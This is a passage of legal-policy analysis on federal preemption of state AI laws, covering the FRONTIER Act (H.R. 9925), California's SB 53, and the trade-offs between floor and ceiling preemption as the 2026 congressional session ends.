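California's training-data law illustrates the difference between a federal ceiling and a federal floor. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Trahan's office said it would preempt the California law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft would have been a ceiling for those three years. If Congress instead set a floor that required less disclosure about training data, or none, California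 could still require its summaries.

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require developers of the most advanced models to manage serious risks, submit to independent audits and report safety incidents, with greater duties for larger developers. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" related to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors and control over state purchasing.

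Most of the laws that the attorneys general listed for the FCC would probably survive this bill. Florida's law on deepfake political ads and New York's on rent-setting software, for example, don't deal with any of those three subjects. California's SB 53 is at much greater risk because it requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, though the word "new" could be read to exempt laws already in force. With this bill, Congress would displace far less state law than the FCC could have through a broad answer to paragraph 53.

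The case for a ceiling is stronger here than it was for chatbot notices. A developer can't easily train a different model for each state, so the strictest state may set the rule for all of them. Supporters of a floor can reply that states noticed many of the problems first, and that Congress might set a weak standard and leave it unchanged for twenty years.

On November 19, after Democrats had won control of the House, Trahan moved toward "floor preemption" in a section-by-section outline. State laws more protective than the bill would stand, and weaker ones would be preempted. SB 53 would survive if it is more protective than the federal law, but someone would have to compare the two, which can be difficult. Suppose Congress gave developers three days to report a serious incident, while a state gave them two weeks but covered more kinds of incident. It isn't obvious which law is more protective,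 and a developer sued under the state law would have an incentive to argue that the federal one is.

A floor would also give up much of the uniformity that the industry wants from preemption. A ceiling has opponents in both parties. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter" when the June draft came out. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate were still offering competing views at a conference in early December. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by January 3, 2027, expires, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would then have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.
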